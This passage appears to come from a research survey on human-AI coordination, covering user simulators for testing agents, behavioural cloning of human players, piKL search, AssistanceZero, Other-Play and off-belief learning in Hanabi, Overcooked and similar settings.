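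The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of the human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8 percent. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or play characters than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

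People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators. Twenty-nine percent of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. People used a polite expression in 15 percent of their messages, and GPT-4o used one in 49 percent.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, an order number. The human customer typed only a name and a postcode. The agent could not find the account and asked again, and later the person was unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave the same name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

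People also reacted differently than simulated users did when something went wrong. In an airline task, a person gave the agent the wrong reservation code. As the confusion continued, they answered "No" and then repeated "Wrong reservation". Playing the same customer, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another request. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19 percent of its messages, compared with 8 percent for people. An agent tested only with simulated customers like this gets little practice at resolving misunderstandings with someone who won't help.

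The 14-point difference in success comes from an automatic check of the final database, and its results often differed from the human participants' judgments. They considered the task successful in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and failed or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. So the figures do not show that simulated customers were 14 points more likely to get what they wanted. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, and someone trying to recover their own money might be less patient or more careful with the details.

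### Scores that change with the simulator and the speaker

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score by nearly nine points by switching simulators, without improving the agent.

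They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the tasks. They chose the tasks according to how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, taking three tasks from each level between zero and five successes. To compare people with the simulator, they calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with the simulator at level i|,

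where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Because each difference counts as positive, errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

The simulator underestimated the agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors largely cancel in a simple average. The choice of tasks fixed the agent's average success rate with the simulator at 50 percent, and its rate with American participants was 45.2 percent. But the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 31 percent of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39 percent of people.

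Part of the error on the hardest tasks may be luck. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent. The agent succeeded on 68 percent of all the retail tasks with this simulator, so rerunning the tasks at the 60 percent level should, if anything, have raised their score.

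The average also hid a difference between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Since the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot separate the effect of wording from that of other differences. Success rates for younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43 and 47 percent, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

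A simulator that resembles one group can make an agent look equally good for everyone. Seshadri and colleagues' simulator predicted the average for the first American group almost exactly but overestimated the second group's by more than ten points.

### Users who do not carry out the advice

Customer-service agents do most of the work themselves once they know what the customer wants, but an assistant that guides someone through cooking a meal depends on that person to act. The user may understand the advice and still ignore it, forget a step or carry it out too late. If the planner assumes a user who always follows advice, it will count a mistake as prevented as soon as the assistant warns about it.

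*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with less obedient simulated users. The assistant watches a simulated person cook, tidy a home or change phone settings, and gives advice along the way. The users differ in skill, speed, tolerance of interruptions and trust in AI. Their trust determines how much evidence they need before accepting a suggestion. At planned moments, the program makes the user make a mistake, such as plating raw food or skipping a step. The user returns to normal behaviour after accepting the assistant's correction.

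The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 53.5 percent of tasks in time, ranging from 89 percent for phone settings to 14 percent for household tasks. These averages do not show how many failures were due to rejected advice, because they combine trusting and distrustful users and because the assistants also made mistakes.

Delay can also make good advice useless. In the main test, every reply in the kitchen arrived after a fixed short delay. When Zheng and colleagues used the models' actual response times instead, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate fell from 61 to 33 percent. The simulated cook kept working while it waited, and some warnings arrived after the mistakes they were meant to prevent.

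In a comparison with 45 people using the kitchen simulation, the simulated users were fairly realistic in how often they followed suggestions (similarity score 0.77) and disagreed with the assistant (0.88). But they talked far more than people did, so their score for how often they spoke was only 0.05. An assistant that relies on users to announce what they are doing would look better with these simulated users than with quiet human cooks.

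The choice of simulator mattered even more than in τ-bench. In separate experiments, the same untrained assistant succeeded in the kitchen 33 percent of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user and 64 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the user does the physical work, a more capable simulated user can complete more tasks whatever the quality of the advice.

### Why simulated people are too sensible

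A language model that plays a user usually knows the user's goal and pursues it efficiently, while real people are less consistent. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested this by comparing language models' predictions of what people would choose with people's actual choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. A typical problem might offer a choice between a certain 5 dollars and a 50 percent chance of 10.

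Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices with the simple rule of choosing the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o made predictions that were less rational and closer to what humans had done.

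Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but still poor at predicting people. In some cases, GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

In a second experiment, the models inferred a person's preferences from a choice that person had already made among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that human observers drew from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A simulated user behaves as we expect people to behave, which makes the simulated conversation inaccurate but may also make it convincing to a developer who reads it.

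These were models from 2024, and choosing between gambles is very different from asking for a refund. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar tendency in business decisions, where language models standing in for people came closer to the optimal choices on average. The pattern held only partly in an experiment that measured how strongly forecasters reacted to new data. People's reaction was 0.59 in a stable market, where the ideal was 0, and 0.89 in an unstable one, where the ideal was 0.94. All the models reacted less than people in both, which brought them closer to the ideal in the stable market but took them further from it in the unstable one.

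Telling a simulator to be less sensible does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. In a test on 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human rate of 11 percent. But uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human rate of 6 percent, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The simulator's score on the researchers' 100-point index of overall realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

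### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

An unrealistic simulator could still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Language-model judges with access to the simulated user's goal scored each conversation.

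Three of the simulators were role-playing language models. The basic version was given a goal and told to act like a user, as in CollabLLM and many other systems. Another began with a real user's opening message, and a third had a personality description such as "Be Impatient". The fourth simulator was the same underlying model trained to predict what real users had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. This is behavioural cloning applied to users' messages.

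The researchers then tested the assistants with the simulators, on WildBench (a benchmark of real users' requests), and with people. In the study with people, 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they chose between two assistants' replies, shown side by side.

| Simulator used in training | Score with basic role-play user | Score with learned user | WildBench wins against untrained assistant | People's choices over untrained assistant |
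|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real opening | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
| Learned from real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-play user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. This is much like the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. People preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to both. It also scored at least as well with each role-play user as the assistant trained with that user.

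This result does not directly contradict CollabLLM's success. Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing simulator and tested people on similar writing tasks, but the two studies used different assistants, rewards and ratings. Suh and colleagues' experiment better shows what the simulator contributes, because only the simulator changed. It also makes it more plausible that part of CollabLLM's improvement came from GPT-4o's examples.

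When Suh and colleagues replaced the language model behind the personality version of the role-playing simulator with newer, stronger ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant did not improve significantly. But enlarging the learned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68 to 75 percent. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user, while a larger learned model imitates real users more accurately.

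The benefit depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the learned user met 13 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with basic role-play. The two did not differ significantly in maths and coding, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. WildBench and the learned simulator both draw on WildChat, which may favour that assistant on the benchmark. That overlap does not explain people's preference, because they wrote about topics from a separate list. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether a much stronger one would show the same gains.

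### Can a flawed simulator still rank assistants?

If a simulator raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, it would still rank them correctly. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could check whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each study tested only one agent with people. Their results show that simulated success rates can be wrong, but not that relying on them would lead developers to choose the wrong agent.

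In the table, the learned user ranked the five assistants in the same order as WildBench did. The basic role-play user also put the best assistant first, but only by 0.2 points, and it ranked the assistant trained with it above two that did better on WildBench. A developer using it would have seen almost no difference between four assistants of clearly different quality. Even the learned user scored the assistant trained with basic role-play 12 points above the untrained one, while people had no clear preference between them.

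Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, took a different approach to realism by rebuilding individual users from recordings of their work with coding agents. Resending a developer's old messages to a new agent doesn't work. For example, a complaint that the first agent saved its changes too early makes no sense to an agent that waited. Their program therefore extracts what the developer wanted, what they would accept as a solution, and what prompted each request. After every turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which requests now apply, updates its record of what the agent has achieved, and writes a reply in the developer's style.

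To test whether the simulator reacts as the developer would, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One repeated actions to which the developer had objected, and the other avoided them. They scored each replay by the share of goals met, multiplied by

(real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

If the real developer sent five messages after the opening request and the simulated one needed eight, the score falls by a third. With this simulator, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66 percent of the comparisons. With three other types, it won 51 to 56 percent. A simulator that could not tell the agents apart would give 50 percent. In 52 percent of the replays checked, though, this simulator mistakenly asked for work that the real developer had never requested.

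Kim and colleagues then used it to rank five coding models and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten pairs of models. This is encouraging, since a random order would do that well only about 4 percent of the time. But a ranking based on an earlier simulator that mostly reused the recorded messages agreed on eight of the ten, so the evidence that the new method ranks models better is one additional pair.

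The models' ranking also depended on how the users behaved. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where the developer's requests did not depend on what happened during the session. On the 23 tasks where some requests arose only in response to events, such as a failed test, it came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first. A simulator that states every request at the start would turn the second kind of task into the first, so a developer whose requests emerge along the way could choose the wrong model.

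## Can the assistant learn the right human policy from data?

When researchers replaced a role-playing simulated user with one trained on real people's messages, people preferred the resulting assistant. This suggests a general way to correct a wrong partner model, which is to learn the model from recordings of what people do.

The standard method starts with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded players. Researchers then freeze this clone, make it the second player in the game, and train an assistant by reinforcement learning until it is roughly a best response to the clone. During this training, the clone is part of the assistant's environment, like the time the soup takes to cook. Carroll and colleagues got their best Overcooked results by first training the assistant with a copy of itself and then gradually switching to the clone.

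But clones differ from people in several ways, and the second step can make the differences matter more.

### How clones differ from people

A clone learns from many people at once. Suppose half the players in the ring-shaped kitchen always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone that is given only the current positions will assign each direction a probability of one half at every step, so it may keep reversing direction, which no player did. A clone with a memory can do better, because its earlier steps show which kind of player it is imitating.

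Averaging can also remove mistakes. If ten players each blunder in a different situation, the other nine choose well there, so a clone that always makes the most popular move never blunders. This may be why the Hanabi clone that Hu and colleagues trained in 2022 averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, while the games it learned from averaged 15.88.

With strong players the error goes the other way, and the model plays worse than the people it imitates. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate players of different ratings. The weakest versions seem to outplay the people they imitate, but the version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games. Strong players look ahead, and a network that picks each move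 without looking ahead cannot fully match their play.

Clones are least reliable in situations that the recordings do not cover, and their own small errors lead them into those situations. If each move has a 1 percent chance of leading to an unfamiliar situation, about 63 percent of games will have reached one by the hundredth move. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. The clone that Fukushima and Puphal trained on 1,700 human Hanabi games scored zero in every game with a copy of itself.

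Reinforcement learning can exploit this arbitrary behaviour. Suppose no recorded player ever repeated a hint, and the clone responds to a repeated hint by playing its newest card. If the assistant discovers this, training will reinforce its use of repeated hints as a private signal for "play your newest card". A person who gets the same hint twice will probably just be puzzled.

Hu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when their plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner. A good assistant should also raise a weak partner's score, so this is not proof. Another clue comes from Dizdarević and colleagues, who measured how well each agent in their Hanabi challenge predicted human moves. They used the average of −log(probability of the move the person made), for which lower is better. With two players, the clone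 scored 0.86, its best response 10.82 and an ordinary self-play agent 12.60. By this measure, the assistant trained with a human model played hardly more like a human than the agent trained without human data. The measure heavily penalises confident errors, though, so it does not show how often the agents' choices differed from people's.

### Searching without leaving human habits behind

Jacob and colleagues combined a clone with search. Their approach, which later work calls piKL, chooses each action a with probability

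P(a) ∝ π(a | history) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here π is the clone's probability for the action, Q(a) is the score that the search expects after it, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the policy that maximises the expected score minus λ × D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone. So λ sets the price of behaving differently from people, as this invented example shows:

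| Move | Clone's probability | Expected score | Result with λ = 10 | Result with λ = 2 | Result with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hint | 0.60 | 18.0 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| Discard | 0.39 | 18.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Odd hint | 0.01 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

In cooperative games, the program usually takes the action that maximises Q(a) + λ log π(a) instead of drawing one at random. If the clone assigns one action r times the probability of another, that action starts with a lead of λ × ln r points. The usual hint is 60 times as likely as the odd one, so its lead is 8.2 points when λ is 2 and 0.4 points when λ is 0.1.

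In chess, a moderate amount of search made play both stronger and more human. Adding search to the strongest Maia program raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. The gain was much smaller for weaker players, who presumably plan less. When the search gave too little weight to the clone, the share fell to 52.4 percent. In both chess and Go, some settings beat the original clone in more than 90 percent of games while also predicting people better.

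### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues built their Hanabi agent, piKL3, around this formula. They started with a clone trained on about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a general board-game website, and then took three steps:

1. They modelled players of different strengths. The program generated 250,000 games in which both players searched, each with its own λ. Players with a λ near 10 stayed close to the clone, and those with a λ near 1 played better. A new network learned to imitate all of them, with the approximate λ as an extra input. Depending on that input, it averaged 21.81 to 22.66 points with a copy of itself.
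2. They trained a best response to this network, with a λ of 0.1 pulling it towards the original clone. An action that people choose 100 times as often as another then wins unless the other is worth at least 0.46 points more. This makes it harder for training to establish odd signals that bring only a small gain.
3. They added search during play, with 5,000 rollouts per move. The search draws possible hands from a learned belief and simulates a partner who behaves like the human model from the first step. It uses a λ of 2 and stays close to the best response from the second step instead of the clone.

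The third step is meant to catch gross errors. A person will eventually bring about a situation that never came up in training, and the network's choice there can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose it gives 99 percent to playing a card and 1 percent to discarding it. With a λ of 2, this gives playing a lead of about 9.2 points. But if the team has one life left and the card is almost certainly unplayable, nearly every rollout of playing it ends immediately with a score of zero, while discarding leads to perhaps 18 points. That difference exceeds the lead, so the search chooses to discard. If the rollout scores differed by only half a point, the search would keep the network's choice.

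This works because the rollouts apply the true rules of the game, which hold in unfamiliar situations too. It works less well for mistakes that show up only in the partner's response, because the same human model predicts that response in the rollouts.

### Playing with strangers and experts

In the first of two experiments with people, 56 volunteers of varied skill each played three games in random order: one with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat, all players had random usernames, and the agents paused before difficult moves so that their speed would not give them away. The average scores were:

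| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The difference between the two agents was not significant. In total, piKL3 scored about 25 points more over its 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two games with newcomers. The plain best response did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players.

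Both agents averaged more points than the human experts, but the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so this lead could be chance. The pattern across skill levels is clearer. Experts scored 23.14 with one another but only 9.12 with beginners. Part of that drop must come from the beginners' weaker play, but the agents played with the same beginners. Beginners and intermediate players, pooled, averaged 12.3 points with human experts and 17.5 with the plain best response, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. So a more suitable partner could probably have scored several more points with these players than the experts did.

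Skilled humans also fail with partners who do not share their conventions. An expert who gives a finesse to a beginner has the same problem as a self-play agent paired with a stranger. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts do well together because their community has settled on a few well-known systems. The agents instead learned from BoardGameArena, where fewer experts play, which may be why they suited ordinary players better.

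The second experiment tested whether piKL3 plays better with experts than the plain best response does. The experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, knew which one they were playing with, and earned 60 cents per point. The plain best response averaged 21.21 points over 111 games, and piKL3 averaged 22.23 over 113 (p = 0.097). Perfect games made up 22.5 percent of games with the plain best response and 31.9 percent with piKL3 (p = 0.058). These p-values match the published standard errors only if the tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would double them. The evidence that piKL3 is better is therefore suggestive at best, and it does not show which of the three steps helped.

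Experts did better with both agents here than in the single games of the first experiment. They may have learned the agents' habits, but the comparison cannot establish this because the pay and the participants also differed.

### Helping someone build an unknown house

In Hanabi, both players know what they are trying to achieve. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that also has to work out the goal. It uses an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. A blueprint shows the person which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build, while the assistant sees only what the person does. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

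The researchers recorded five people over just 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping. They then compared several partner models trained on this data or by reinforcement learning alone:

| Partner model | House completed alone after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Prediction loss for people building alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising agent (AlphaZero) | 100% | 100% | 6.85 |
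| Clone | 41% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Clone with piKL search | 75% | 91% | 1.98 |
| *Real people* | 80% | 95% | – |

The reward-maximising agent was too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted them best, but its errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding piKL search brought its speed close to the human rate and reduced its accuracy only slightly. Memory also mattered, as a clone without it had a loss of 2.13.

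The assistant's network outputs a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, and predictions of the finished house and the human's next action. To plan, AssistanceZero simulates an action, samples a human response from its predictions, and scores the result by averaging over its predictions of the finished house. Ordinary reinforcement learning had mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. With AssistanceZero, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated human's work from 200 actions to 158.

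Removing the search after training did not hurt these results. The assistant was tested with the same simulated human it had trained with, so the test contained few of the surprises that search is supposed to handle. The result therefore does not contradict the reason for searching in piKL3.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build the same house five times. After a practice round, they did four rounds in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed other wrong ones by itself.

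This is good evidence that planning with a learned human model can help real people, though the study is small. The study does not show how much the human model contributed, because no participant played with an AssistanceZero assistant trained on a different human model. In simulation, assistants trained with the piKL models did best across a range of partners, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst. House-building also depends less on convention than Hanabi does, because a correctly placed block is useful, and the assistant can learn something about the house from it, even if nobody agreed on what it means.

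*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the framework to language-model assistants, using a prompted language model as the assistant's model of the user. This model deliberately differs from the user simulator in the tests, so the assistant doesn't plan with a perfect model of the user. But both are simulated users and may be unrealistic in the same ways.

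*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over T rounds, the human and the assistant together earn a total reward within about T^(3/4) of 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policy would have earned. The average shortfall from that 63 percent benchmark shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. It provides one algorithm for the assistant and another for the human, and real users may not follow theirs.

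### How much data is enough?

There were only 18 building sessions, compared with 240,000 Hanabi games, probably because planning can predict much of what a builder does once the goal is known, so the recordings only have to add pace and habits. In Hanabi, planning cannot reveal that a community uses a colour hint to mean "play this card", because the community could have chosen another meaning.

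In the 2025 Hanabi challenge, training the cloned human policy on about 54 times as many two-player games raised the score of the best response to it by 3.2 points. With three players, about 38 times as many games raised the score by 6.9 points. The gains might be smaller with real people, because the models that stood in for human players learned from the same large collection of games.

Rare actions take the most data to learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the person would have done if their goal had been different. Suppose people give a certain hint 2 percent of the time when a card is playable and 0.2 percent of the time when it is not, while the clone puts both figures at 0.5 percent. If the card had a 30 percent chance of being playable, the hint should raise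 this to 81 percent, but an assistant using the clone leaves it at 30. Yet the mistake adds only about 0.005 to the clone's average prediction loss, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would not notice it. Fukushima and Puphal's clone failed in this way, losing the rare conventions while keeping the common ones.

In Overcooked, it is unclear whether human data is worth collecting. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested agents with 114 people. An agent trained with varied artificial partners scored higher than one trained as a best response to a clone of human players, and people preferred it. But the clone had learned from half of only five recordings per kitchen, so the study did not test the clone-based method at its best. In the Hanabi challenge, the clone-based method finished ahead of the one using varied artificial partners.

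Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might not need human data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained such an agent with varied artificial partners. Playing with 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods in two kitchens where it had not trained, although four of those methods had trained there. But no participant played with a best response to a clone, so it remains unknown whether good human data would still help.

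### Can a model of everyone describe one person?

Suppose that half of all players give a colour hint exactly when a card is playable, and the other half give one half the time regardless. As in the earlier example, the card has a 30 percent chance of being playable. A perfect model of this population gives the hint a probability of 0.75 for a playable card and 0.25 for any other, so the belief after a hint is

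0.3 × 0.75 / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.56.

If a successful play scores +1 and a failed one −1, playing the card gains about 0.13 points on average, so the assistant plays it. This is the right bet with a random stranger. But the correct probability of success is 1 with one kind of player and 0.3 with the other. Five out of eight hints come from the second kind, and playing after those hints loses 0.4 points on average. More recordings of other people would make the 0.56 estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards 1 or 0.3.

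During a game, a model with a memory can narrow down which conventions a person uses if their earlier moves are revealing. The skill input in piKL3 describes how strongly someone plays, not which conventions they use. Hu and colleagues left it out of the partner model for the final search so that the agent would not have to guess each person's skill level. They leave adapting to individual players over repeated games to future work.

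People also change in response to the assistant. In Laidlaw and colleagues' recordings, a clone trained only on people building alone was slightly worse at predicting people with a helper than one trained on assisted sessions. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly recording people with the latest assistant and retraining the clone on those games. Even then, an assistant trained with a clone that does not adapt cannot learn to make use of a person's ability to adapt.

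## Can the assistant avoid relying on conventions at all?

A learned human model can describe a population accurately and still be wrong about the person using the assistant. Another approach is to make fewer assumptions about why the human acted, so that fewer can turn out wrong. The simplest version stops agents from building conventions on arbitrary labels, such as the colours of cards.

### Other-Play

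Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes self-play in one respect. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but in every game the program randomly relabels what each copy sees. Swapping the five colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so one copy may see a red card where the other sees a blue one. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π, π). Other-Play maximises the average of

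J(π, φ(π))

over all relabelings φ that leave the game unchanged, where φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped.

In the lever game from the first section, the nine full-value levers are interchangeable, so an agent that always pulls one of them matches its relabeled copy only one time in nine. Relabeling can't swap the 0.9 lever with another, because no other lever has the same value, so both copies can pull it every time. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which ordinary self-play never settles on.

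In Hanabi, relabeling the colours rules out a code in which red means "play your first card" and blue means "discard it", since the partner may see those colours swapped. It still allows a code in which every colour hint means "play your fifth card", because that rule doesn't depend on which colour is named. Hu and colleagues found this convention in one of their Other-Play agents. It is much like the fifth-card discard signal that Siu and colleagues described.

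Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher with 15 of the 20 players and lower with three. Its teams still lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 85 percent for the self-play agent's teams.

Some conventions are equally good without being relabelings of each other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) gives a small example in which two players earn one point whichever of two actions they agree on, but one action gives the point immediately and the other a step later. The paper's method learns transformations that turn one successful policy into another, then trains agents to work with the transformed versions. In Hanabi, agents trained with all 120 colour relabelings (Other-Play) averaged 8.61 points with agents from other training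 runs, while agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 21.64. Other-Play has scored much higher than 8.61 with other training algorithms, so the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. In a harder version of Overcooked, the learned transformations raised the score with agents from other runs from 6.7 to 15.8, but the agents' score with themselves fell from 162 to 28.

Most such tests pair agents produced by the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) reports that agents from different implementations of Other-Play coordinated about as well as agents from separate runs of one implementation. The test covered only one game, Yokai.

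### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning goes further by using one partner model for the past and another for the future. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with a fixed base policy, π₀, and train a new policy, π₁. The agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, and it assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. If h is what the agent has observed so far, the value of its position is

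V(h) = Σₓ B₀(x | h) · V₁(x).

Each x is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B₀(x | h) is the probability of x if π₀ chose all the past actions, and V₁(x) is the expected future reward if everyone follows π₁ from x onward. The agent chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the value of taking action a first and T is a small number that controls how random the choice is.

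If π₀ chooses every action at random, the partner's hint is equally likely whatever cards the agent holds. Its probability therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, and the card that was playable with probability 0.3 stays at 0.3. The agent learns only what the rules guarantee, for example that the card is red. The resulting policy, called grounded play, does as well as possible using grounded information alone.

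Fukushima and colleagues point out a small exception. A hint must identify at least one card, so a hand with five colours and five ranks allows ten hints, while a hand with one colour and five ranks allows six. A player who chooses at random among legal moves is therefore slightly more likely to give a particular hint about the second hand, so the hint reveals a little about which hand it is. In their simulations, this changed failure rates by at most about half a percentage point.

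Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate these values exactly, so Hu and colleagues first train a belief network on games of random play. At each turn during training, the program draws a hand from this network, applies the agent's move in the imagined game, and has the partner respond with the current version of π₁. The agent learns from the imagined result. They note that giving a self-play agent the grounded belief as an extra input would not work, because the agents would still develop conventions.

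### Why there is only one solution

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob cannot. Alice can end the game for a gain of 1 point, switch on a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can end it for a gain of 0.5 points or guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

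Self-play agents use the bulb as a code, but a lit bulb means a cat in some runs and a dog in others. When agents from different runs play together, they score +10 about half the time and −10 the rest.

With off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as if Alice had chosen it at random. A guess after seeing it is worth 0 on average, so he stops for 0.5 points. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob names the animal he sees and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Alice's options are worth 0.5, 1 and 5 points, so she removes the barrier. The players learned this in all ten training runs.

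The separate assumption about the future is essential. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner also ignores the bulb, but it expects Bob to choose at random even after he has seen the pet. Removing the barrier is then worth about −4.8 points, so the agent ends the game for 1 point.

In self-play, the meaning of the bulb and Bob's best response depend on each other, so two opposite codes can both be stable. In off-belief learning, the base policy fixes the meaning in advance, so the calculation can start at the end of the game, where the rewards determine the best action, and work backwards one turn at a time. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so the result never depends on an arbitrary tie-break. Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of base policy and T leads to exactly one π₁. They also prove that π₁ paired with itself scores at least as well as π₀ paired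 with itself, except for a possible loss of up to T/e per turn, where e is about 2.718.

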